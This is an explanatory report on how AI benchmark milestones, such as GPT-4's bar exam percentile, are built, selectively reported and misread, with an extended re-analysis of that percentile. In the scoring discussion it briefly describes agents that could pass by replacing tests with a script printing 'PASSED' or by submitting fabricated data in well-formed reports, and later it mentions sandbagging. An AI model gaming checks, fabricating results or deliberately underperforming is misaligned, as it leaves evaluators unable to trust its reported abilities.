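# How selectively chosen AI milestones shape public and policy beliefs

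## How a test result becomes a public milestone

A capability milestone is a single result, such as an exam pass or a record score, that someone presents as a sign of how capable artificial intelligence (AI) has become. One example, reported in 2023, is that OpenAI's model GPT-4 passed a bar exam, the test for entry to the US legal profession. Most milestones come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. A simple benchmark might be a thousand animal photographs, with one point for each animal correctly named.

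Benchmark results influenced opinion and funding long before chatbots. In 1987, the first speech-to-text benchmark of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the most advanced AI systems could not outperform plain statistical methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the disappointment contributed to about 25 years of low interest and scarce funding. Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network easily beat its rivals at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark.

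In an invented example, a company called Alder builds a language model, a program that reads and writes text, and tests it on TaxCheck, a benchmark of 500 multiple-choice questions about household tax returns. Weeks later, a newspaper prints the headline "AI beats accountants at tax".

The headline combines three claims: the model answered 86% of TaxCheck's questions correctly, it can apply tax rules to a household's circumstances, and it can do an accountant's job, which includes getting missing receipts from a client and noticing when a figure looks odd. A model could get that score without being able to apply the rules. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. If the correct option in TaxCheck is usually the longest one, a model can score well by picking long options, and the test has low construct validity as a measure of tax reasoning.

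People often take a high score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, to mean that a model can do PhD-level science. In the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, head of benchmarking at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defends the narrower claim that models that do well on GPQA Diamond can answer other questions of that kind. Answering such questions does not show that a model can run a research project.

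### Tasks, scaffold and scoring

A benchmark's developers first choose its tasks. The developers of TaxCheck, a hypothetical benchmark, took theirs from a textbook because textbook questions have settled answers, which left out clients with disorganized receipts. Real benchmarks are also selective. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning and found that they focus heavily on science and mathematics. Chemistry and physics make up 90% of GPQA Diamond, and mathematics makes up 41% of another test, Humanity's Last Exam. A reader who takes either score as a measure of general knowledge will overestimate how well the test measures knowledge of history or law.

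A textbook may also have been on the web when Alder trained its model. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, which lets the model recall an answer it could not have worked out. Testers can seldom rule it out. Models train on huge, barely curated collections of web pages, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that nobody running the test knows or controls what the model saw. One defense is a held-out test, whose authors keep the questions from developers so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. TaxCheck's authors could lock away 100 questions and run the model on those themselves.

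Some benchmark tasks are faulty, and the faults can raise or lower scores. SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the benchmark's 731 public tasks and repaired or discarded 480. In 141 of these, the hidden tests required something the instructions didn't state, so a correct solution could fail. In 34 others, the tests were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass.

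Next Alder chooses which version of its model to run and which scaffold to use, meaning the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools and number of attempts. Alder's model scores 78% with one try per question and no tools. It scores 86% when it has a search tool and five tries per question, and the software takes the most common answer. Both figures are accurate, but only one appears in the press release. In a similar real case from early 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam for its Deep Research tool, which could search the web, while the test's makers had not allowed search in their own runs (Tech Brew, 2025).

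Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involved re-running the code behind scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of them in one scaffold and 51.3% in another, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in the scaffold where GPT-5.4 did badly, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher when each model ran in its own developer's scaffold. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite a public leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared scaffold, while changing only the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.9% to 55.4%.

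Dan and colleagues, however, tested three models with three scaffolds each on the repaired tasks, and found that scores moved by less than two points for two of the models and by 7.5 points for the third. The first two were already solving over 95% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared rankings of the same models under different scaffolds and found anything from close agreement to almost none, depending on the benchmark. Readers therefore cannot adjust scores by a standard amount to account for the scaffold, so reports need to name the one used.

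Scoring comes third. TaxCheck offers four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. When Alder's engineers remove the options and ask for a written answer, the score falls from 86% to 74%. This is a format effect, a change in score caused by how testers ask a question or collect and grade the answer, while the underlying task stays the same. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) measured a format effect on questions about images, which it had cut to two options each. When it restored the original options, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points for people and 18 to 26 points for models. Part of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, since a guess between two options is right half the time.

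An automatic grader can also reward the wrong thing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of data retrieval on which the top models scored 97.5 out of 100 and a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8. Most of the score came from the fixed code around the models. The grader checked the form of each report but not whether the figures were true, so a well-formed report lost no points for fabricated data. Grading errors can also hide ability. The original SWE-Bench Pro setup failed 44 runs by two strong models because it could not install its own tests over a file they had edited. The same setup would have given full marks to an agent that wrote no code for the task and replaced the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

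### People, press releases and headlines

A score of 86% means little to most readers without a human score to compare it with. The reference group is the people testers compare a model with when they state a percentile or speak of "human level". Alder's reference group is 40 accounting students, who averaged 80%. Practicing tax advisers would have averaged 92%, which is higher than the model's 86%.

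The conditions under which people take the test matter as much as who they are. Kang and colleagues gave people the same image questions under several viewing conditions and compared their results with those of 20 models. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, 13 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, only six did. Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as the standard because it is closest to how testers treat the models. Readers can rarely tell which conditions produced a human score. Of 101 reports introducing image-question benchmarks, 52 gave no human score, and just one stated a time limit for its human participants.

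Researchers disagree about which people AI systems should be compared with. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience in the fields of its tasks, paid them to study the literature first, and compared AI systems with the best human attempt at each task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model could be far above "human level" by this standard but below it by TasteVal's. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the contradiction between headlines comparing AI with people to the choice of tasks and humans. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks testers to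 report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

Alder ran nine benchmarks, and its press release features the three on which the model did best. This is selective reporting, which means publishing some results and leaving out others depending on how good they are. Nothing in the press release is false, but picking the best of several noisy results tends to make the model look better than it is. Baack and colleagues found 231 different benchmarks highlighted in 139 model releases by 11 leading developers during 2025. Only one developer highlighted any given benchmark in 63.2% of cases, which makes it hard to compare companies. This does not prove that anyone hid bad results, because the data contain only what the companies chose to publish.

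A developer also chooses what to call the ability a benchmark measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under "Reasoning", and one developer moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Few readers will notice that these labels are claims about what the score shows.

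Newspaper coverage is the last step. Alder's press release describes a system that "outperformed accounting trainees on a standard tax benchmark". The reporter has room for only six words, so they leave out the trainees, the search tool and the five tries. Research on how journalists handle such material is mixed. Baack and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who found that industry sources tend to lead news coverage of AI and that reporters often take their claims at face value. They also cite João Magalhães and Rik Smit, who read newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil and found less hype than a sense that AI's impact is inevitable and its course disputed.

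Readers then interpret the result through human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. A person who scores 86% on a tax exam can almost certainly copy a number from one form to another, so readers assume a model with that score can too. But AI models have jagged capabilities, which means they do well on tasks people find hard and fail at some that people find easy. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports from Stanford University's annual survey of the field that models beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions, while a top model read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Projection can also make readers underestimate a model, as when someone sees the clock result and concludes that the science result must be a trick.

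### Why milestones attract attention

A milestone such as "passed the exam" is concrete and needs no explanation, unlike a table of 40 scores with margins of error. The comparison with humans is a sensible part of its appeal. Romero and colleagues criticize most such comparisons but still consider them essential for judging which human tasks AI can automate and for informing the public and policymakers, since people have a sense of what other people can do.

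Record scores also make it easy to describe AI development as a race. According to The Decoder's summary of the Stanford survey, American and Chinese models have traded the top spot since early 2025, and the leading American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. That gap is smaller than several of the scaffold effects above, but it still lets people name a leader and a runner-up. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) found that commercial and competitive pressures often favor record scores over wider social concerns. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, expects people to keep using them despite their flaws because they want a quick way to tell whether each new model is better.

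### Saturation, and where AI stands

Records come quickly partly because the tests keep changing. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If five rival models all score between 97% and 99% on TaxCheck, their order is mostly noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the margin of error on 60 language benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated. Held-out tests were no less saturated than public ones, though the sample included only four held-out tests. On a valid test, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, so it is not a defect in itself.

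Researchers usually respond by retiring the old benchmark and writing a harder one. This happens quickly in coding, where SWE-bench gave way to a cleaned-up subset, SWE-bench Verified. The best score on that subset rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to The Decoder's account of the Stanford survey. SWE-Bench Pro followed, and then the repaired version by Dan and colleagues, which leading models had almost completed on the day it came out. Each replacement resets the scale, so a newer and better model may get a lower headline score than its predecessor did on the older test.

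Models reach top scores on benchmarks this fast because AI in December 2026 is very capable, and that remains true despite the flaws in individual milestones. Claude Opus 5 failed four of the 642 repaired coding tasks, without internet access and with every solution re-graded in a clean environment. It may have remembered some of the fixes from training, since they are public and older than the model. Memory is a less likely explanation for success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that sets new problems every year. As early as July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of its six problems under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal score, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Adamczewski at Epoch AI set out to build a coding benchmark, MirrorCode, that would be really hard for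 AI, but before its release models could already rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines without seeing its source code. Adamczewski guesses this would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

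## Three views of what AI milestones show

Most researchers who study AI testing accept that benchmarks cover narrow tasks and that companies prefer to publish flattering results, but they disagree about what milestones show. Some think milestones overstate what AI can do (the overstatement view). Others think individual milestones are flawed but together reflect a real trend, which keeps surprising people who discount it (the trend view). A third group thinks the main problem is how people generalize from results, so that an AI's failures mislead as much as its successes (the inference view). Several researchers discussed below hold parts of more than one view.

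### The overstatement view

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed little about how it had built the model but published a long list of exam results, including a reported 90th-percentile score on the bar exam. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded that year in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They suspected that GPT-4 had seen some of the test questions in training. It solved all ten easy programming-contest problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorized old solutions. Narayanan and Kapoor could not run the same check on the exams because they had no clean way to sort the questions by date. They noted that the bar exam questions were probably not in the training data, since OpenAI appears to have used a new exam.

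Their larger objection applies even when the exam questions are new. A model that has read many similar questions can answer them with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. The candidate will later use that deeper reasoning on problems with few past examples to copy, such as working out what a new court ruling means for a client. Bar exam questions also resemble one another far more than they resemble a lawyer's daily tasks, so training on past exams may raise a model's score much more than its usefulness to a law firm. And the exam gives too much weight to legal knowledge, where language models are strongest, because practical skills are hard to test in a standardized format.

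Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to observe how professionals used AI tools in their own jobs, as well as count their output. A Microsoft executive had reported that 40% of the code submitted by users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was AI-generated and unmodified. Much business code is routine, and programmers would otherwise copy and paste it, so if Copilot was writing that part, it was saving them almost no time.

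Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, extends their argument from exams to benchmarks in general. It separates progress in AI methods from progress in applications, meaning products that people use to get something done. The essay argues that benchmarks are useful for measuring methods, but that people mistake them for measures of applications, and that this confusion has driven much of the hype about imminent economic transformation. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan also distinguishes capability from reliability, since a model may manage a task in a test and still fail too often for anyone to build a product on it. None of this means that AI is unimportant, and in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they did not choose the word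 "normal" to trivialize the work of adapting to AI.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains how a model can give right answers for the wrong reasons. In a 2018 case, a neural network classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. Doctors often photograph malignant lesions next to a ruler, and the network had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. A model's accuracy can also depend on the exact wording of a test. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Psychologists who study babies and animals design control experiments to catch such effects, but Mitchell complains that AI researchers have not generally adopted them.

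Mitchell concludes that benchmark performance rarely predicts what an AI system can do in the real world. Her examples show that scores can mislead, but not how often, and such examples can quickly become outdated. For example, Mitchell had earlier found that changing some details of a business-school exam question was enough to make ChatGPT get it wrong, which the AI Snake Oil essay cited as a possible sign of memorization. But a reader who tried the same prompt on GPT-4 reported that it answered correctly every time.

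*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research center, is the fullest source on the range of possible faults in benchmarks. It reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024, over half of them from 2023 or later, and sorts their criticisms into nine groups, from badly documented data to developers who game the results. Eriksson and colleagues chose works whose main subject was the limitations of benchmarks, so the number of publications does not show what share of benchmarks are bad. Some of the faults they list make AI look weaker than it is. For example, developers can program a model to underperform on a test, a practice known as sandbagging.

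*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a better guide to how common these problems are, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. The creators of more than half the benchmarks either used a contested definition of the ability they were testing or did not define it. For slightly less than half, the creators gave no evidence or argument that the test measured that ability, though some of those tests may still be valid.

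Branford and Kraft suspect that people keep overselling results, despite the well-known faults, for economic and political reasons. High scores bring a company prestige, customers and public trust, and the companies that profit most from calling a model "human-like" also claim to know the technology best. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that Meta's team "fudged" its Llama 4 results "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and neither organization disclosed this until OpenAI announced a model that did well on it. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Esposito and Zhang (2026) likewise argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that control over benchmarks brings power over the public story of AI progress.

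This part of the case is plausible but unproven. Branford and Kraft concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove. The Llama 4 and FrontierMath cases show that companies sometimes act on the incentive to exaggerate, which is a good reason to check their figures. But the incentive alone does not show that any particular score is too high.

### The trend view

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, lists most of the criticisms above and writes, "All of this is true." He then asks why benchmarks still drove so much progress. Statistical theory recommends restricting access to test questions, yet for nearly a decade researchers competed on ImageNet, whose test images anyone could download and reuse.

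Hardt argues that model rankings on ImageNet carried over to other datasets, but accuracy scores did not, even between similar datasets. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other sets of images. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web material made as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. ImageNet results could therefore show which of two designs was better, but not how often either would be right on other images.

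Hardt does not extend this reassurance to today's language models. Developers train them on different material, so a worse model can outrank a better one because its training included more questions like those on the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. Modern benchmarks also merge many tasks into one ranking, which makes the order fragile. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's place over five tasks, and model A leads model B by beating it on three of them. Then a weak model, C, is added, which comes last on those three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's places are now 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, and B's are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so B has the better average although neither A nor B has changed. Quanta Magazine says Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

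Evidence for a trend in language models therefore has to come from elsewhere. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put results from 38 benchmarks on a single scale and found a steady rise in the estimated capability of the best models. Pooling benchmarks reduces the influence of any one faulty test, but it cannot remove a fault they all share. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind funded the work and develops some of the models.

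Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that past milestones meant more than skeptics now remember. One example is the Winograd schema, a sentence in which a reader needs everyday knowledge to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The jug wouldn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", "it" must be the jug. People once listed success on these puzzles among the signs that AI with human-like general ability had arrived. Models mastered them without immediately transforming the world. Burnham replies that the result was still important because handling ordinary language had been one of the main obstacles to useful AI. He accepts that some milestones were poor signs of general ability, such as Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov. His colleague Tom Adamczewski is less convinced about the language puzzles and doubts that AI would have had much impact if progress had stopped there.

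Burnham also points to the money investors and customers have put into AI. Investors might be reacting to the same hype that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize, so growing revenue from people who use the products is better evidence.

Past forecasts also support the trend view. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most were too low. Todd also points to mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Two of the overstatement view's main objections do not apply to these results. A model cannot memorize a solution that nobody has found, and mathematicians want the solutions for their own sake, so nobody has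 to guess whether success on a test will carry over to something useful. The results do not show that the same model could do other kinds of work, such as running a law office.

### The inference view

People often draw conclusions from an AI's score as if its skills went together the way a person's do. Mitchell observes in The Yale Review that a person with one skill often has similar ones, but that this does not hold for AI, whose capabilities are jagged.

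Two research teams have turned this observation into a theory of public belief. Dreyfuss and Raux, in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect AI to struggle with tasks that humans find difficult. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found that a more capable model can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because people trust it with the wrong tasks.

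Suppose two accountants try the tax model from Alder, the invented company whose model scored 86% on TaxCheck. The first asks it a hard question about foreign income and gets an excellent answer, so she lets it copy figures between forms unsupervised, which it does badly. The second happens to start with the copying, sees the errors and never asks about foreign income. Both misjudge the model, even though they saw its real performance. They needed to know which tasks it does well. A single score does not show that, however accurate it is, so a cleaner test or a more honest press release would not have helped them.

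On this view, whether people overestimate or underestimate AI depends on which results they happen to see, and they have no general tendency to overestimate it. Adamczewski gives an example in the Epoch AI podcast. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than people saw when models were scoring about 50%. A person who could answer such questions could also do many other things.

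The way people talk about AI may encourage the mistake. Mitchell notes that chatbots refer to themselves as "I", and that the name "artificial intelligence" suggests an individual mind. Two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, preferred "complex information processing". Some scholars would rather compare language models with libraries or the printing press, and on that view an IQ test would seem an unsuitable way to assess them.

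The inference view is limited because the problem it describes may shrink. If developers fill in the gaps in what models can do, assumptions based on human abilities will become more accurate, and projecting them onto models will do less harm. People may also learn from daily use which tasks to hand over. Neither change would make a contaminated score more accurate.

### Where the views agree

Researchers in all three camps think people read too much into single results. Burnham, whose job involves defending benchmarks, says people expect more from them than was ever justified. One of his examples is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from a wide range of digital work. Its name suggests an effect on gross domestic product, but the tasks are self-contained, and the model receives the documents it needs and produces a report. Burnham thinks mastery of GDPval would show that office workers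 can delegate such tasks, which could transform their working day without replacing them. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same point about lawyers and the bar exam.

The critics acknowledge that AI is capable. The AI Snake Oil essay calls GPT-4 "genuinely exciting", and Mitchell credits AI with major improvements in weather prediction. Todd, on the other side, agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

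Part of the remaining dispute is about different uses of the same benchmark score. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* observes that defenders treat benchmarks as a compass, which shows whether one model is better than another, while critics attack them as a certificate that a model has reached a certain level. A benchmark can rank models well and still be poor evidence that a model has reached a given level.

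A simple formula from Esposito and Zhang helps to show when the compass fails too. They write a model's score as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is the model's real quality, *ξ* is systematic bias from causes such as contamination, *ε* is random noise and *B* is the validity of the benchmark. As *B* falls, the noise grows. Leave the noise aside and suppose that Alder's model scores 86 this year, of which 10 points are bias, so its real quality is 76. If last year's model scored 70, also with 10 points of bias, the improvement of 16 points is real even though both scores are too high. But if last year's bias was only 2 points, quality rose from 68 to 76, and half of the apparent progress is false. The trend view can survive constant exaggeration. It is in trouble if exaggeration is growing.

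### Questions that divide the views

The table gives, for each disputed question, the findings that would support each view.

| Question | Favors the overstatement view | Favors the trend view | Favors the inference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do exam scores compare AI fairly with people? | Models do much worse at the job than people with the same score | Models with higher exam scores do better work, even if the comparison with people is off | Models beat people with the same score at some parts of the job and trail them at others |
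| Had models already seen the questions? | Scores fall sharply on new questions, and newer models do no better on them | Newer models also improve on new questions | People misjudge models even when the questions are new |
| How much does selective publication inflate results? | Models do far worse on tests their developers did not pick, and the gap is growing | The gap is small or steady | People who see all the results still form the wrong expectations |
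| Do high scores carry over to real work? | Models fail at messy tasks even with skilled, willing users | Models that gain on benchmarks also gain on messy tasks | Results depend on whether users can tell which tasks to hand over |
| What do people conclude from successes and failures? | Successes raise expectations too far, and failures correct them | People dismiss results that later turn out to matter | Successes and failures both mislead, in opposite directions |
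| How do milestones affect government decisions? | Officials act on abilities that AI does not have | Officials discount real progress and act too late | Officials expect too much of AI at some tasks and too little at others |
| Have people expected too much or too little progress? | Forecasts of practical effects prove too high | Forecasts prove too low for practical effects as well as scores | Forecasts err most where AI's strengths differ from people's |

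Several of these questions depend on whether AI has a general ability that rises over time or a collection of separate skills. Burnham suggests keeping two very different benchmarks hidden, say one of routine office work and one of video games, and watching whether models improve on both at once. If they did, that would favor the trend view, although a developer might by chance have bought training tasks that resembled one of the hidden tests. Ho and colleagues already have some evidence. Their model assumes that a single number can describe each AI system's capability, which they admit is false, but it still accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that involved images. Systems seem to share a general upward trend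 but differ in what they are good at, so a user can't predict how a system will do on a particular task from the trend alone.

Economic statistics are a poor way to decide between the overstatement and trend views. Weak effects on GDP could mean that models cannot do the work, or that they can but firms have been slow to adopt them. Trials in which willing workers use AI on their ordinary tasks would distinguish between these explanations.

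Comparisons with forecasts need similar care. If benchmark scores rise faster than forecasters expected, defenders of the trend view will see faster progress, but critics can argue that developers have become better at the tests. Revenue and solved mathematical problems are harder to explain that way, and both have exceeded most of the forecasts Todd examined. However, most of those forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

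## Whether exam scores compare AI fairly with people

The bar exam score that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in March 2023 has mostly held up, but its "top 10%" ranking came from comparing it with an unusually weak group of candidates.

The Uniform Bar Exam takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The rest come from six essays and two performance tests, in which candidates use a packet of documents to write, for example, a legal memo. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 all three parts. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, for 157 points, and got 84 points on the essays and 56 on the performance tests, a total of 297. OpenAI's own figure was 298. States set their pass marks between 260 and 273, so GPT-4 would have passed in all of them. ChatGPT, which ran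 on an older model, got 213 and would have failed in all of them.

### The February candidates

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the bar exam, does not publish percentiles. OpenAI gave no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10%", although it explained how it had ranked GPT-4 on most other tests. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) traced the claim to a probable source, a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues. The footnote used a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration" to place GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported that the chart came from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

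Illinois holds its exam in July and February, and most people who take it in February have already failed in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Repeaters do much worse than first-time takers, which lowers February scores overall. The median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July. A score of 298 was higher than about 90% of February scores but only 68% of July scores.

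July candidates also include repeaters, about 23% nationally, so Martínez next estimated GPT-4's rank among first-time takers only. He then estimated its rank among first-time takers who passed, since candidates must pass to become lawyers.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois) | about 90th percentile | about 95th | about 69th |
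| July takers (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last row has two figures because Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile and his table of results gives the 45th. His method shows which is right. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has two parameters: the mean, *μ*, and the standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how widely scores are spread. The mean for first-time takers was 287.6. Nobody publishes the standard deviation, so he worked it out from New York's pass mark and pass rate with the formula

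*σ* = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*

where *x* is the pass mark and *z* is the number of standard deviations between the mean and a candidate who just passes. His published percentiles imply a *σ* of about 35. GPT-4's distance above the mean is then

(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations

and on a bell curve about 62% of people fall below that point.

For those who passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That is about 31% of first-time takers, which leaves 69%. GPT-4 beat 62% of the original group, and half of those people are now gone:

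(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 31 / 69 ≈ 45%

The same steps give 48% for a score of 300, which matches Martínez's conversion table. The abstract's figure probably comes from rounding GPT-4's score up to 300.

GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers was calculated by assuming a bell curve, but it does not depend much on the estimated spread because the score is so close to the mean. The score would be at the 64th percentile with a standard deviation of 30 and at the 60th with one of 40. GPT-4 would have needed about 332 points to reach the 90th percentile of first-time takers.

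The right comparison group depends on the question. July takers are a reasonable choice for comparing GPT-4 with the people who usually sit the exam. People who passed seem a better choice for comparing it with lawyers, but, as Martínez acknowledges, that comparison is flawed because candidates have little reason to aim above the pass mark. By his method, a new lawyer who scored 275 would rank in the bottom tenth of those who passed, despite having the same license. The groups also change over time. The average multiple-choice score in July fell from 142.4 in 2025 to 140.7 in 2026, according to NCBE (2026), the examiners' organization. If the spread of scores stayed the same, GPT-4's multiple-choice score would rank two or three percentiles higher against the 2026 candidates than against the 2025 candidates.

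Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism, telling Reuters that the 90th percentile was a conservative estimate. They had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point addresses the problem of people retaking the exam. Martínez's July chart also predates the pandemic, so switching from February to July keeps the comparison pre-pandemic. All three researchers agreed that any percentile is uncertain without published score distributions.

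Public accounts had dropped the qualifications almost at once. The day after the launch, Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile without mentioning which candidates it was compared with. Oranje (2023), in *AI and the Bar Exam*, an article in the examiners' magazine, applied the 90th percentile to the multiple-choice part alone. Some reports of the correction contained errors too. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* placed GPT-4 in the 15th percentile of first-time takers on essays, but that was its rank among those who passed. Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* gave 297, the total for the whole exam, as the multiple-choice score.

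### How the researchers graded the essays

The percentiles above depend on GPT-4's score being correct. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times, GPT-4 got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result, but he had doubts about the essays.

Official graders use a detailed point sheet for each question. They first train on the same 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, until they give consistent marks. Two of the researchers who ran the test, a law professor and an attorney, graded GPT-4's essays. They knew which answers came from an AI, and they had no formal grading guide. They compared the answers with "representative good answers" published by Maryland, which does not disclose the marks those answers received. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce official grading, but said they had marked conservatively and that peers who checked a sample gave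 the same marks or higher.

They also made the task easier by splitting each essay question into its subquestions, because GPT-4 gave more detailed answers when it received them one at a time. Human candidates get the whole question at once and must decide how much to write on each part.

The conversion to points is also uncertain. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests, and its 140 points out of 200 are the same proportion, 70%. Real examiners rescale written marks to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores, so an average of 4.2 might have earned more or fewer than 140 points. Small errors in points can change the percentile considerably because many candidates score near the middle. With nine fewer points on the written parts, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers on those parts to the 24th.

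Later research on grading supports some of this concern. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had AI models grade open-ended exam answers with and without an official answer to check against. Without one, the grades were much less consistent, and they were more generous. Lin's graders were models, so the size of the effect may be different for law professors. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, cites a check of the largest disagreements between professors and AI graders on US exams, which found that both had made mistakes. The review concludes that the best-supported way to compare legal AI models is to use an AI grader that has an expert-written grading guide and has been tested against legal experts.

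Even with these doubts, GPT-4 almost certainly passed. It scored 28 points above the most common pass mark, and Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong for it to fail. He also estimates that OpenAI's models rose from the 2nd percentile of first-time takers to the 62nd in a single generation. His estimates for both models are lower than OpenAI's, so he considers the improvement at least as impressive as the one OpenAI advertised.

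### Law exams since GPT-4

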